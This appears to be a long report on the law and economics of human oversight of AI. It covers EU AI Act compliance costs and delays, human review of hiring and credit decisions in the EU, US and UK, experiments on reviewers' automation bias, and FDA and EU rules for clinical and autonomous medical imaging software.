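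The Commission's impact assessment gave a lower estimate of at most around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify some of the systems. Much of the gap probably comes from the cost of work that companies would do even without the law. For example, a careful developer tests a model's accuracy anyway, so the Act adds only part of that expense.

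The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal estimates the cost of human oversight separately, at about €5,000 to €8,000 a year for deployers. This covers the time people spend watching and correcting a system, but not the provider's work on a stop function.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the 2021 study to estimate a total compliance cost of more than €30 billion. CEPS (2021), a research institute that helped write the study, objected that the think tank seemed to have applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although the study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would bear the main costs. CEPS also objected that the total included the cost of work that companies would do anyway. Both objections seem right, and correcting for them reduces the total by at least nine-tenths.

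A second dispute concerned quality management systems, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it designs and checks its products. Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's study, counted the cost of setting one up, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Whether this is a new cost depends on the company. A maker of insulin pumps has needed such a system for years, while a start-up that ranks CVs may not have one. The Omnibus now lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified version, which reduces the start-up's costs.

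This item may also explain some of the highest estimates. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which calls for postponement, gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers, followed by up to €150,000 a year. Its examples are makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment. It also argues that these firms already follow the world's strictest safety rules, which makes it harder to see why the AI Act would cost them so much more.

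### The figure of €23,850 to €40,400

A newer estimate puts the cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills attributes it to the Commission without naming a document, and applies it to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules. The Commission's 2025 staff document gives a lower figure of €13,000 to €17,500 for compliance and verification together. Even with the 34% that officials add when standards are missing, the total is about €17,400 to €23,500, just below the bottom of Mills's range. The newer estimate is best left out of budgets and arguments until someone finds an official source for it.

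The 34% figure also calls for some caution. It comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. Asked how much more compliance would cost without standards, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, about 13% expected 50 to 80%, about 27% expected 20 to 50%, and the rest gave no figure. The officials do not show their calculation, but one can reproduce their average by using 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the next two and zero for everyone who gave no figure. If the companies that gave no figure are left out, the average is about 57%. The sample was also very small. The survey covered 44 companies, and the percentages fit either 15 or 30 answers to this question.

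Officials then applied the 34% to their 2021 totals of €100 million to €500 million a year for compliance and about €100 million for verification. From this, they concluded that waiting for standards would save businesses €68 million to €204 million a year. Businesses will save this money only if the standards arrive before the new dates. None of the savings listed in the document comes from lighter human oversight.

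### One-off and recurring costs

The official figures do not clearly separate one-off costs from recurring ones. The 2021 study gives an annual cost per product, although a provider designs a stop function only once. The table sorts the main costs by how often a company is likely to pay them.

| Cost | Who pays | How often | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and testing override functions | Provider | Once per design | No separate official figure |
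| Verification before sale | Provider | Once, and again after a substantial modification | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Quality management system | Provider without one | Set-up once, then upkeep | Hundreds of thousands of euros to set up, according to Mueller |
| Record-keeping and monitoring after sale | Provider and deployer | Continuously | Partly included in the Commission's €10,000 |
| Time spent overseeing the system | Deployer | Every year | €5,000 to €8,000 |

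Only one-off costs can delay the launch, because they come before it. In another estimate in the same document, Commission staff value an hour of work at €40. At that rate, €10,000 for all of the high-risk requirements together buys 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. If the estimate is roughly right, a typical provider could do this work while it finishes the product. But the estimate is an average, and a poor guide to the cost of a device that doses insulin by itself and needs a tested manual mode.

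### Who wanted the delay

Industry had asked for a delay before the Commission proposed one. In October 2025 the industry group EAIF (2025) called for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months and for early access to near-final drafts of the standards. In the Commission's consultation, 77.5% of companies developing AI named the timetable for the high-risk rules as their main difficulty. The German AI Association, KIBV (2026), welcomed the proposed conditional start, which the final law dropped.

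Banks also welcomed the delay, which Clancy (2026) describes as a breather for them in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. They use AI to assess borrowers, which the act lists as high-risk. The delay did not cover their chatbots, and from August 2026 banks had to tell customers when they were dealing with one.

Civil society groups opposed the change. EDRi, a Brussels-based advocacy group, called the Commission's wider package a "sweeping deregulation agenda", CIO Dive reported. In the consultation, consumer associations, other non-governmental organisations and some standardisation bodies argued that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Article 111 strengthens their case, because a provider that built its override functions in time for August 2026 spent money that a slower competitor may now never have to spend.

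Commission officials accepted that a later start would delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. They considered the delay proportionate because companies might otherwise find the rules unworkable or extremely expensive to follow. This argument is fair for systems that need a notified body, since a company cannot obtain an assessment from a body that does not exist. It is weaker for a hiring tool, whose provider does its own assessment and could have built a way to override a ranking without waiting for a standard.

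Other critics think the law did too little for business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has only given itself more time. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), from the American think tank ITIF, warns that US firms, the leading suppliers of AI to the EU, still face significant compliance costs, and calls for simpler rules.

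Raposo is right about human override, since a provider that has to comply in 2027 must offer the same five abilities as one that would have had to comply in 2026. The burden did change for some companies, such as machinery makers and those whose products qualify for the exemption. For everyone else, the value of the extra time depends on whether the standards bodies, governments and the Commission finish their work. If the standard on human oversight is still missing in November 2027, providers will be in much the same position as in the summer of 2026 and will have a precedent for requesting another delay.

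## Hiring and credit: human review as a duty and as a way out of the rules

Some rules require employers or banks to have a person review an AI system's decisions about job applicants or borrowers. Other rules apply only when no human takes a real part in the decision, so a company can avoid them by adding a reviewer. Both kinds of rule have to distinguish real review from a click on "approve".

The earlier example of a supermarket chain that hires cashiers with a software firm's CV-ranking program can show how this works in different markets. The program works like the systems that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It extracts facts from each CV and from the job description, turns both into strings of numbers, and scores how closely they match. It then ranks the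 applicants by score. The chain can run it in three modes:

- Auto-reject: the program refuses everyone who scores below 40 out of 100, and no recruiter sees their applications.
- Shortlist: a recruiter sees the 50 highest-ranked applicants and chooses among them. Nobody opens the other applications.
- Full review: a recruiter opens every application, sees the score beside it and decides.

Full review is the only mode in which a human reviews every applicant. In shortlist mode, the recruiter makes the final decision on 50 people, and everyone ranked lower is rejected on score alone.

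### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Software set to reject applicants automatically is an obvious case of such a decision.

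Article 22 allows such decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a recruiter really makes the decision. Otherwise, the chain needs one of the three exceptions and will usually have to provide human intervention afterwards to applicants who ask for it.

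This tempts employers to have someone glance at the rejections and call the process human. In joint guidance in 2018, European data protection authorities said that the reviewer's involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells that score to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every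 time.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, count the case among those in which the Court has linked human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions.

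The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning creates a problem for shortlist mode, in which the score decides the outcome for everyone below fiftieth place. It also creates a risk for full review if recruiters almost always follow the score. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", so an employer's best evidence is probably a record of how often its recruiters depart from the ranking. A chain that regularly interviews low-scoring applicants has a much better case than one that never has.

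It also matters who produces the score. If the chain runs the program on its own applicants, the chain makes the decisions. A firm that kept profiles of job seekers and sold their scores to many employers would be much closer to SCHUFA's position, and might itself have to answer to the applicants.

### The AI Act looks at the task

Adding a reviewer helps a provider far less under the AI Act, because a system's high-risk status depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, who can review and override its recommendations. The tool is almost identical to the software firm's program, and the Commission classes it as high-risk because the rankings are still a primary input to the decision.

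Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance software vendor Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission had promised a final version by the end of the year. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte wrote in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that there was no formal timetable.

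Article 6(3) of the Act does offer a way out for systems with a listed use, such as recruitment. The provider can exempt a system that does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
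- performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before someone assesses them.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's likely performance at work. A program that scores CVs for suitability profiles applicants, so the supermarket chain's program would be high-risk however many recruiters reviewed each application.

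Human work can still affect the classification, but mainly when it comes before the AI's work. For example, a program might check a recruiter's written reasons for contradictions after the recruiter has finished assessing the applicants. The European Commission accepts tools that flag errors in finished human work, provided they do not produce a substantially different result. For tools that compare a decision with earlier ones, the Commission says that a "proper" review must reconsider the evidence behind the original assessment together with the system's finding, and that the system must explain any discrepancy it flags. This exception is narrow in hiring, because a program that judged whether the recruiter had underrated a particular applicant would probably be profiling that applicant.

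The provider could instead remove the ranking. The draft exempts tools that schedule interviews, check a professional licence against an official register, or organise the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The software firm could therefore avoid Article 14 by selling its CV reader in the EU without the scores. This version would save the firm work, but it would lack the feature most customers pay for.

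The firm cannot avoid the rules by selling the CV reader and the ranker as separate modules, because the European Commission assesses modules together if their joint output influences the decision. A line in the terms of service that forbids use in hiring is also not enough if the provider's "overall presentation," in the Commission's words, promotes that use.

Shortly before the July 2026 amendments, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) wrote that a provider relying on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, and must also register the system. Nobody outside the company has to approve the exemption first, but an authority can challenge it later. A company that wrongly exempted its ranker could then turn out to be selling a high-risk system without the required override functions.

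### Where the line falls in credit

The AI Act also classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score as high-risk. These systems, too, remain high-risk even if a loan officer can ignore the score. The draft guidelines cover a credit agency that passes its scores to a lender, so an agency like SCHUFA cannot avoid the Act by leaving the decision to its customers.

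The exclusions depend on the system's purpose. The European Commission's draft excludes from the high-risk category systems that assess only companies, even if they check the owner's own creditworthiness as backing for the company's loan. It also excludes systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud and systems that only value collateral, such as a house. The draft also leaves out scoring for services the Commission considers non-essential, including premium credit cards and holiday loans. If a bank uses the same model for holiday loans and mortgages, the model is high-risk.

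Software that only sets an interest rate is not high-risk, but software that also assesses the borrower in the same process is. A bank could separate the two functions, though the assessment would still be high-risk. None of these exclusions affects Article 22 of the GDPR, so a bank that automatically refuses holiday loans may still have to offer human intervention.

### California, Colorado and the United Kingdom

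California's rules are the clearest example of human review exempting a tool from regulation. The state's privacy agency completed its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially helped a human decide, but the agency dropped that provision, which excluded many tools that only advise.

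The definition of human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In full review mode, a trained recruiter who reads each CV and can ignore the score would meet this test, and the program would fall outside the rules. Approving a list of rejections without opening the applications would not meet this test.

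If the rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. This suits a company that wants to automate its first decision and employ reviewers only for disputed cases. Employers do not have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal if they use the tool only to assess whether someone can do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. They still have to notify applicants before using it. Lenders are less affected because California's privacy act exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of the data they hold.

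Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that would have let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in the spring of 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law appears to cover tools that "materially influence" important decisions, and to give people human review of an adverse result to the extent commercially reasonable. Under that wording, the ranking program could still be covered even if a recruiter reads every application, because its score could still influence the result.

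The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. More significantly, organisations can make most such decisions without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, which CVs often contain.

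| Rules | What changes if a recruiter really decides each case | What auto-reject mode requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Article 22 no longer applies | One of three exceptions, usually with human intervention on request |
| EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | Nothing; the ranker is still high-risk | The override functions in Article 14 |
| California (from January 2027) | The rules on automated decisions no longer apply | Notice, plus an opt-out, an appeal or the hiring exception |
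| Colorado (from January 2027) | Probably little, if the score influences the result | Notice, and human review after a rejection where commercially reasonable |
| United Kingdom | The rules on solely automated decisions no longer apply | Information, and a way to contest the result before a human |

The software firm could cover all of these markets with one program and different settings. In the EU it would probably ship the program with auto-reject off, and by December 2027 it would have to add the five abilities that Article 14 requires. A British customer could switch auto-reject on, but would need a page where applicants can dispute the result and a filter that keeps sensitive data out of the score. In California the firm would need a notice for applicants and an appeals queue for customers that choose the appeal option. Giving every customer the strictest version would be simpler,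 but an American employer may not want to pay for reviewers that its own law does not require.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

All of these rules assume that a human with the right powers will notice when the machine is wrong. The European Commission's own research centre tested this assumption in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who ran the experiment, describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

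The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs, while a "fair" model did not. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants, without AI or with one of the two models, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

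The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers had told them which kind they were using. They followed neither very closely, and when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

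The biased advice still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and they discriminated against women with the generic model, which strongly favoured men. A small, consistent bias can add up over thousands of choices, even if each reviewer feels independent. The professionals' own preferences affected their decisions as much with AI as without it. In interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

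The setting was artificial, since recruiters don't hire people for their speed at arithmetic on the basis of six facts. But the participants did this kind of work for a living and had an unusually clear warning about the biased model. The EU Policy Lab, the research centre's policy team, concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

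Participants in a University of Washington experiment agreed with the machine much more closely. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 people in the United States chose three of five candidates to interview for jobs such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control how biased they were.

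Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its recommendations, and when it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said people were willing to accept the bias unless it was obvious.

The difference between 55% and 90% is probably due in large part to the experiments' designs. The Washington candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and knew that the generic model took gender and nationality into account. Neither figure is a general rate at which recruiters follow software's advice. But in both experiments, a biased system led people to make biased choices even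 though they were free to reject its advice.

In an earlier field experiment with 181 recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that some put in less effort, or were "falling asleep at the wheel" as he called it, when the AI was better.

### Training and design that may help

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023 the software has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025 in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*.

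The researchers measured fairness as the ratio between the rates at which qualified women and qualified men were selected. If recruiters contact 8% of the qualified women and 10% of the qualified men, the ratio is 0.8. By this kind of measure, lists that recruiters compiled by hand were fairer than the AI's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

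It may have helped that the system hides each candidate's name, photo, date of birth and gender, and lets recruiters look well beyond the AI's suggestions. They viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average. However, Kaya and Bogers did not assign vacancies at random. Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard a job seemed to fill, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed from the start. Kaya also works for Jobindex. Adding people to a contact list is also a different task from reinstating applicants whom a program has rejected, because a recruiter in shortlist mode never sees those applicants.

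An interface can also change people's decisions without changing their accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that gives a recommendation with designs that do not. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes, although they performed equally well overall. Experts shifted too. A company that tested only its reviewers' accuracy would have missed this shift. The results suggest showing recruiters the evidence for and against an applicant before the score, or leaving the score out.

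The effort required to override an AI system also affects whether reviewers do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Many review screens let a recruiter confirm a rejection with one click but require a written justification to reverse it. A fairer screen would require the same effort for both.

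Training has weaker support so far. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences, but most of the bias remained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends practice on cases known to be wrong, much like AESIA's forced errors. It also recommends that overriding should not hurt the careers of staff who are measured by speed. This may matter more than any course, because a recruiter with a target of 60 applications an hour has only a minute for each.

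The provider may not know enough to train the supermarket's recruiters properly. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider of a hiring tool built on another company's language model depends on that company for technical information. If the provider cannot find out when the model misreads a CV, it can hardly tell the recruiters what to look for.

### What review costs in staff

Suppose the supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications a day. The figures in this example are invented. A recruiter needs 12 minutes to read an application, consider the score and decide, and works productively for six hours a day.

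| Design | Applications reviewed | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every application | 2,000 | 400 | 67 |
| Review only a flagged 10% | 200 | 40 | 7 |
| Review the flagged 10% and a random 5% of the rest | 290 | 58 | 10 |

Reviewing only flagged applications saves 60 salaries, and it works well if the flagged applications include the ones the program gets wrong. But the program often sets the flags itself, for example by picking scores close to the cut-off. Recruiters then miss any mistakes with scores far from the cut-off. If the program has learned to give low scores to people with a gap in their employment, a parent returning to work may score 15 out of 100, too low to be flagged, and no recruiter will review the application.

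Suppose the program wrongly rejects 100 of the 2,000 applicants. If the flags are no better than chance at finding them, about 10 of the 100 will be among the flagged applications, and no one will review the other 90. A random check of 5% of the remaining applications would find four or five of those 90 each day. The check would not directly help the others, but within a week or two the chain would have a few dozen examples and might notice the pattern. It could then correct the program and reopen the old rejections.

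Full review can also fail if recruiters defer to the program. If the 67 recruiters went along with it on 90 of the 100 wrongful rejections, they would correct only ten, the same number that seven fully attentive reviewers would correct among the flagged cases. The Washington result came from a different task, so it does not show that recruiters would defer this often, but it does show why the number of reviewers is a poor measure of protection.

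The staffing decision also determines which laws apply. With 67 real reviewers, the chain can argue that it makes no solely automated decisions. With seven, any rejection among the 1,800 unflagged applications is solely automated. In the EU the chain would then need one of Article 22's exceptions, while in the UK it could go ahead if it offered the required safeguards. In California it could rely on the hiring exception or staff an appeals desk. If 2% of the 1,900 applicants rejected each day appealed, two people would need about eight hours to handle the 38 cases. The staff time needed depends on how many people appeal, and many rejected applicants may never learn that a program made the decision.

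### The effect on launch dates

None of these rules requires the software firm to get a permit for human review before selling the program. Under the AI Act, the firm assesses its own tool. Data protection authorities enforce Article 22 after a decision has been made, often in response to a complaint, and the British and Californian regulators also act afterwards. The firm can usually build a review screen, a record of overrides and a way to reopen rejections while it finishes the ranking model, so the review duty should have little effect on the launch date.

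A chain that has to recruit and train 60 people first may start using the program months later, or begin with a few shops. Full review at 12 minutes per application also saves little time compared with reading the CVs without the program, so the chain may decide it is not worth buying, a loss that would not show up in launch dates.

Article 22 makes it harder to separate delay caused by override requirements from delay caused by data protection law, because it is an override duty within a data protection law. Time spent on staffing reviews and building an appeals process counts as override delay. Time spent on other GDPR work does not, even when the same lawyers do it. For example, the chain must assess the program's risks to applicants' privacy and other rights before using it. If serious risks remain, it must consult the data protection authority, which has up to eight weeks to respond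 and can take six more. If the chain waited all 14 weeks for advice on how long to keep CVs, that would be a data protection delay, even if its reviewers had been ready from the first day.

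## Medical software: when a doctor must be able to check the result

In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, a doctor can check the basis of its advice. California has a similar exemption for hiring tools, which applies when a person really makes the decision. Companies can launch exempt medical software without applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. Software that analyses X-rays or other medical images cannot qualify, even if a doctor carefully checks its results. Some of this software now issues results with no doctor involved.

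### The four conditions

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
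3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition depends on the type of data. Under the FDA guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a single laboratory blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Similarly, a program may use a radiologist's written report but not the X-ray itself.

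Under the second condition, the information must be relevant to the patient's care according to well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate that program, but it would regulate a version that also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction.

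The third condition limits the exemption to software for professionals, which rules out symptom checkers for patients. The FDA also interprets "recommendations" to exclude software that tells a doctor what to do.

The fourth condition is that a doctor must be able to check the result. To help makers meet it, the FDA recommends that they state what the software is for and what data it needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about the patient and flag what is unknown. For example, a doctor who sees that an antibiotic recommendation was made without a kidney test result has a reason to question it.

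Doctors also need time to use this information. The heart program would fail the fourth condition if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would also fail. Faruq and Deoras explain that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Doctors may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

The fourth condition requires only that a doctor be able to review the advice, so software could still be exempt even if a hospital's doctors accept every suggestion without reading it. California's test for hiring tools is stricter on this point because the reviewer must analyse the output.

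### What the 2026 guidance changed

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, and it reissued the new version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The law firm Covington (2026) says the old guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements in such cases if the software meets the other conditions. A program may therefore recommend one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It would still need authorisation if it also analysed laboratory signals to identify the bacteria.

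The FDA did not change its interpretation of the law, so software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device. Its maker depends on a policy that the agency could withdraw without asking Congress. The guidance does not define when only one option is "clinically appropriate".

The policy also exempts a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, which a professional then reviews, revises and finalises. The exemption does not apply if the program reads the image itself, as Aidoc's First Read does when it analyses chest X-rays and drafts the report text. In June 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported that First Read had received a designation that gives a maker closer contact with the FDA during development and review. The designation does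 not permit sale, so Aidoc still has to wait for the FDA, although First Read and an exempt program may look much the same to the doctor who signs the final report.

The FDA's other changes matter less. It moved the exclusion of time-critical software from the third condition to the fourth, which has little practical effect, and put more emphasis on avoiding information overload. Covington notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI or define "time critical", and concludes that it is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

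Software that qualifies launches sooner in the US, because the maker skips the FDA application and can write the explanations doctors need to check the results while it finishes the product. The EU has no matching exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs a certificate from a notified body. The maker of the antibiotic program could therefore launch the same product much later in Europe than in the US. Medical device law would cause that delay, since the doctor's role would be the same in both places.

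### Chest X-rays with and without a radiologist

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, looks for chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal and issues the final report on them by itself. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* quotes its intended use, which is to evaluate X-rays "without the involvement of a radiologist". Radiologists still read the X-rays it does not clear. In 2022, Oxipit announced an EU certificate for ChestLink in class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices.

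The company cited evidence from pilot sites where ChestLink had worked under supervision for more than a year. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports that the software processed more than 500,000 X-rays there with 99% sensitivity and, according to Oxipit, no clinically relevant errors. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software recognises as abnormal. Oxipit (2026) now reports 99.9%. Out of 10,000 abnormal X-rays, the software would wrongly clear about 100 at 99% sensitivity and about 10 at 99.9%.

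ChestLink is still on the market. Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of the product's maker, Oxipit, in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink in preventive check-ups for employees and drivers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that healthy patients can go home quickly after the exam. This makes human override harder, because a doctor who later finds a mistake has to call the patient back.

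Qure.ai's qXR-Detect is an assistive product for a similar task. It highlights and categorises suspicious findings on chest X-rays for emergency doctors, family doctors and radiologists, who then decide what the findings mean. The FDA cleared it in early 2026, according to *Qure.ai nets six new indications cleared by the FDA* (2026). In September, the FDA cleared another product that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Oxipit also has an assistive product, ChestEye, which it introduced in 2019.

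Sectra notes that ChestLink's certificate permits sale in the European Economic Area but not in the United States, where the product would need its own authorisation. Part of the price Sectra agreed to pay for Oxipit depends on regulatory milestones, which suggests that Sectra expects further approvals.

American law does not require a doctor's check in every case. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. A primary care clinic can use it and send only patients with a positive result to an eye doctor. In the trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites behind the decision, the software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The product is now called LumineticsCore and has American competitors that also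 work autonomously.

### A mammogram that nobody reads

The doctor's role can differ within one market. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced an EU certificate for the newest autonomous product, software that reports clearly normal mammograms on its own in organised breast screening. It may not do this for women with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one radiologist reads every mammogram that the software does not clear.

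European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, although about 97% turn out to be normal. The certificate lets Vara sell the autonomous mode across the EU but does not change those programmes' rules. Vara says that some screening guidelines do not yet permit the mode, and it does not expect programmes to adopt it at once. A country that requires two human readers could still use Vara's software to support doctors' decisions, while a neighbouring country that accepted autonomous reporting could use the same software without a doctor's decision.

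Vara attributes the certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks changes in equipment and daily performance at each screening site, as well as how often the site detects cancer and calls women back for further tests. If these measures go outside set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. This is a safe state under the AI Act, because screening continues without the autonomous function. The fallback works only if enough radiologists are available, and there may not be enough if the programme bought the software because it was short of them.

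*Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), published by VI Partners, an investor in Vara, presents ATMON as the human oversight that the AI Act will require. The Act's duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, so they cannot have delayed this certificate, though Vara evidently prepared for them. ATMON is itself software and brings in a person only after it detects a problem.

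Some problems would take a long time to detect from cancer rates alone. Suppose a site screens 100 women a day and normally finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. If the software began to miss one cancer in ten, the site would find about six per 1,000. Chance alone causes larger swings from month to month. The site would have to screen around 60,000 women, which would take more than two years, before the drop stood out clearly, at about two standard deviations. Monitoring the equipment and the software's scores could reveal the fault much sooner, but only if the fault affected them.

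| Product | What it does without a doctor | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| ChestLink | Reports normal chest X-rays | EU, 2022 |
| Vara's autonomous mode | Reports clearly normal screening mammograms | EU, 2026; use depends on national guidelines |
| LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) | Gives a screening result for diabetic eye disease | US, 2018 |
| qXR-Detect | Nothing final; marks findings for a clinician | US, 2026 |

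### How long authorisation takes

Most American AI devices, including qXR-Detect, go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's current target is an average of 112 days from submission to decision. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo procedure instead. The FDA took about three months to decide on IDx-DR this way, from January to April 2018. In the EU, notified bodies have told the European Commission in surveys that a new certificate usually takes 13 to 18 months.

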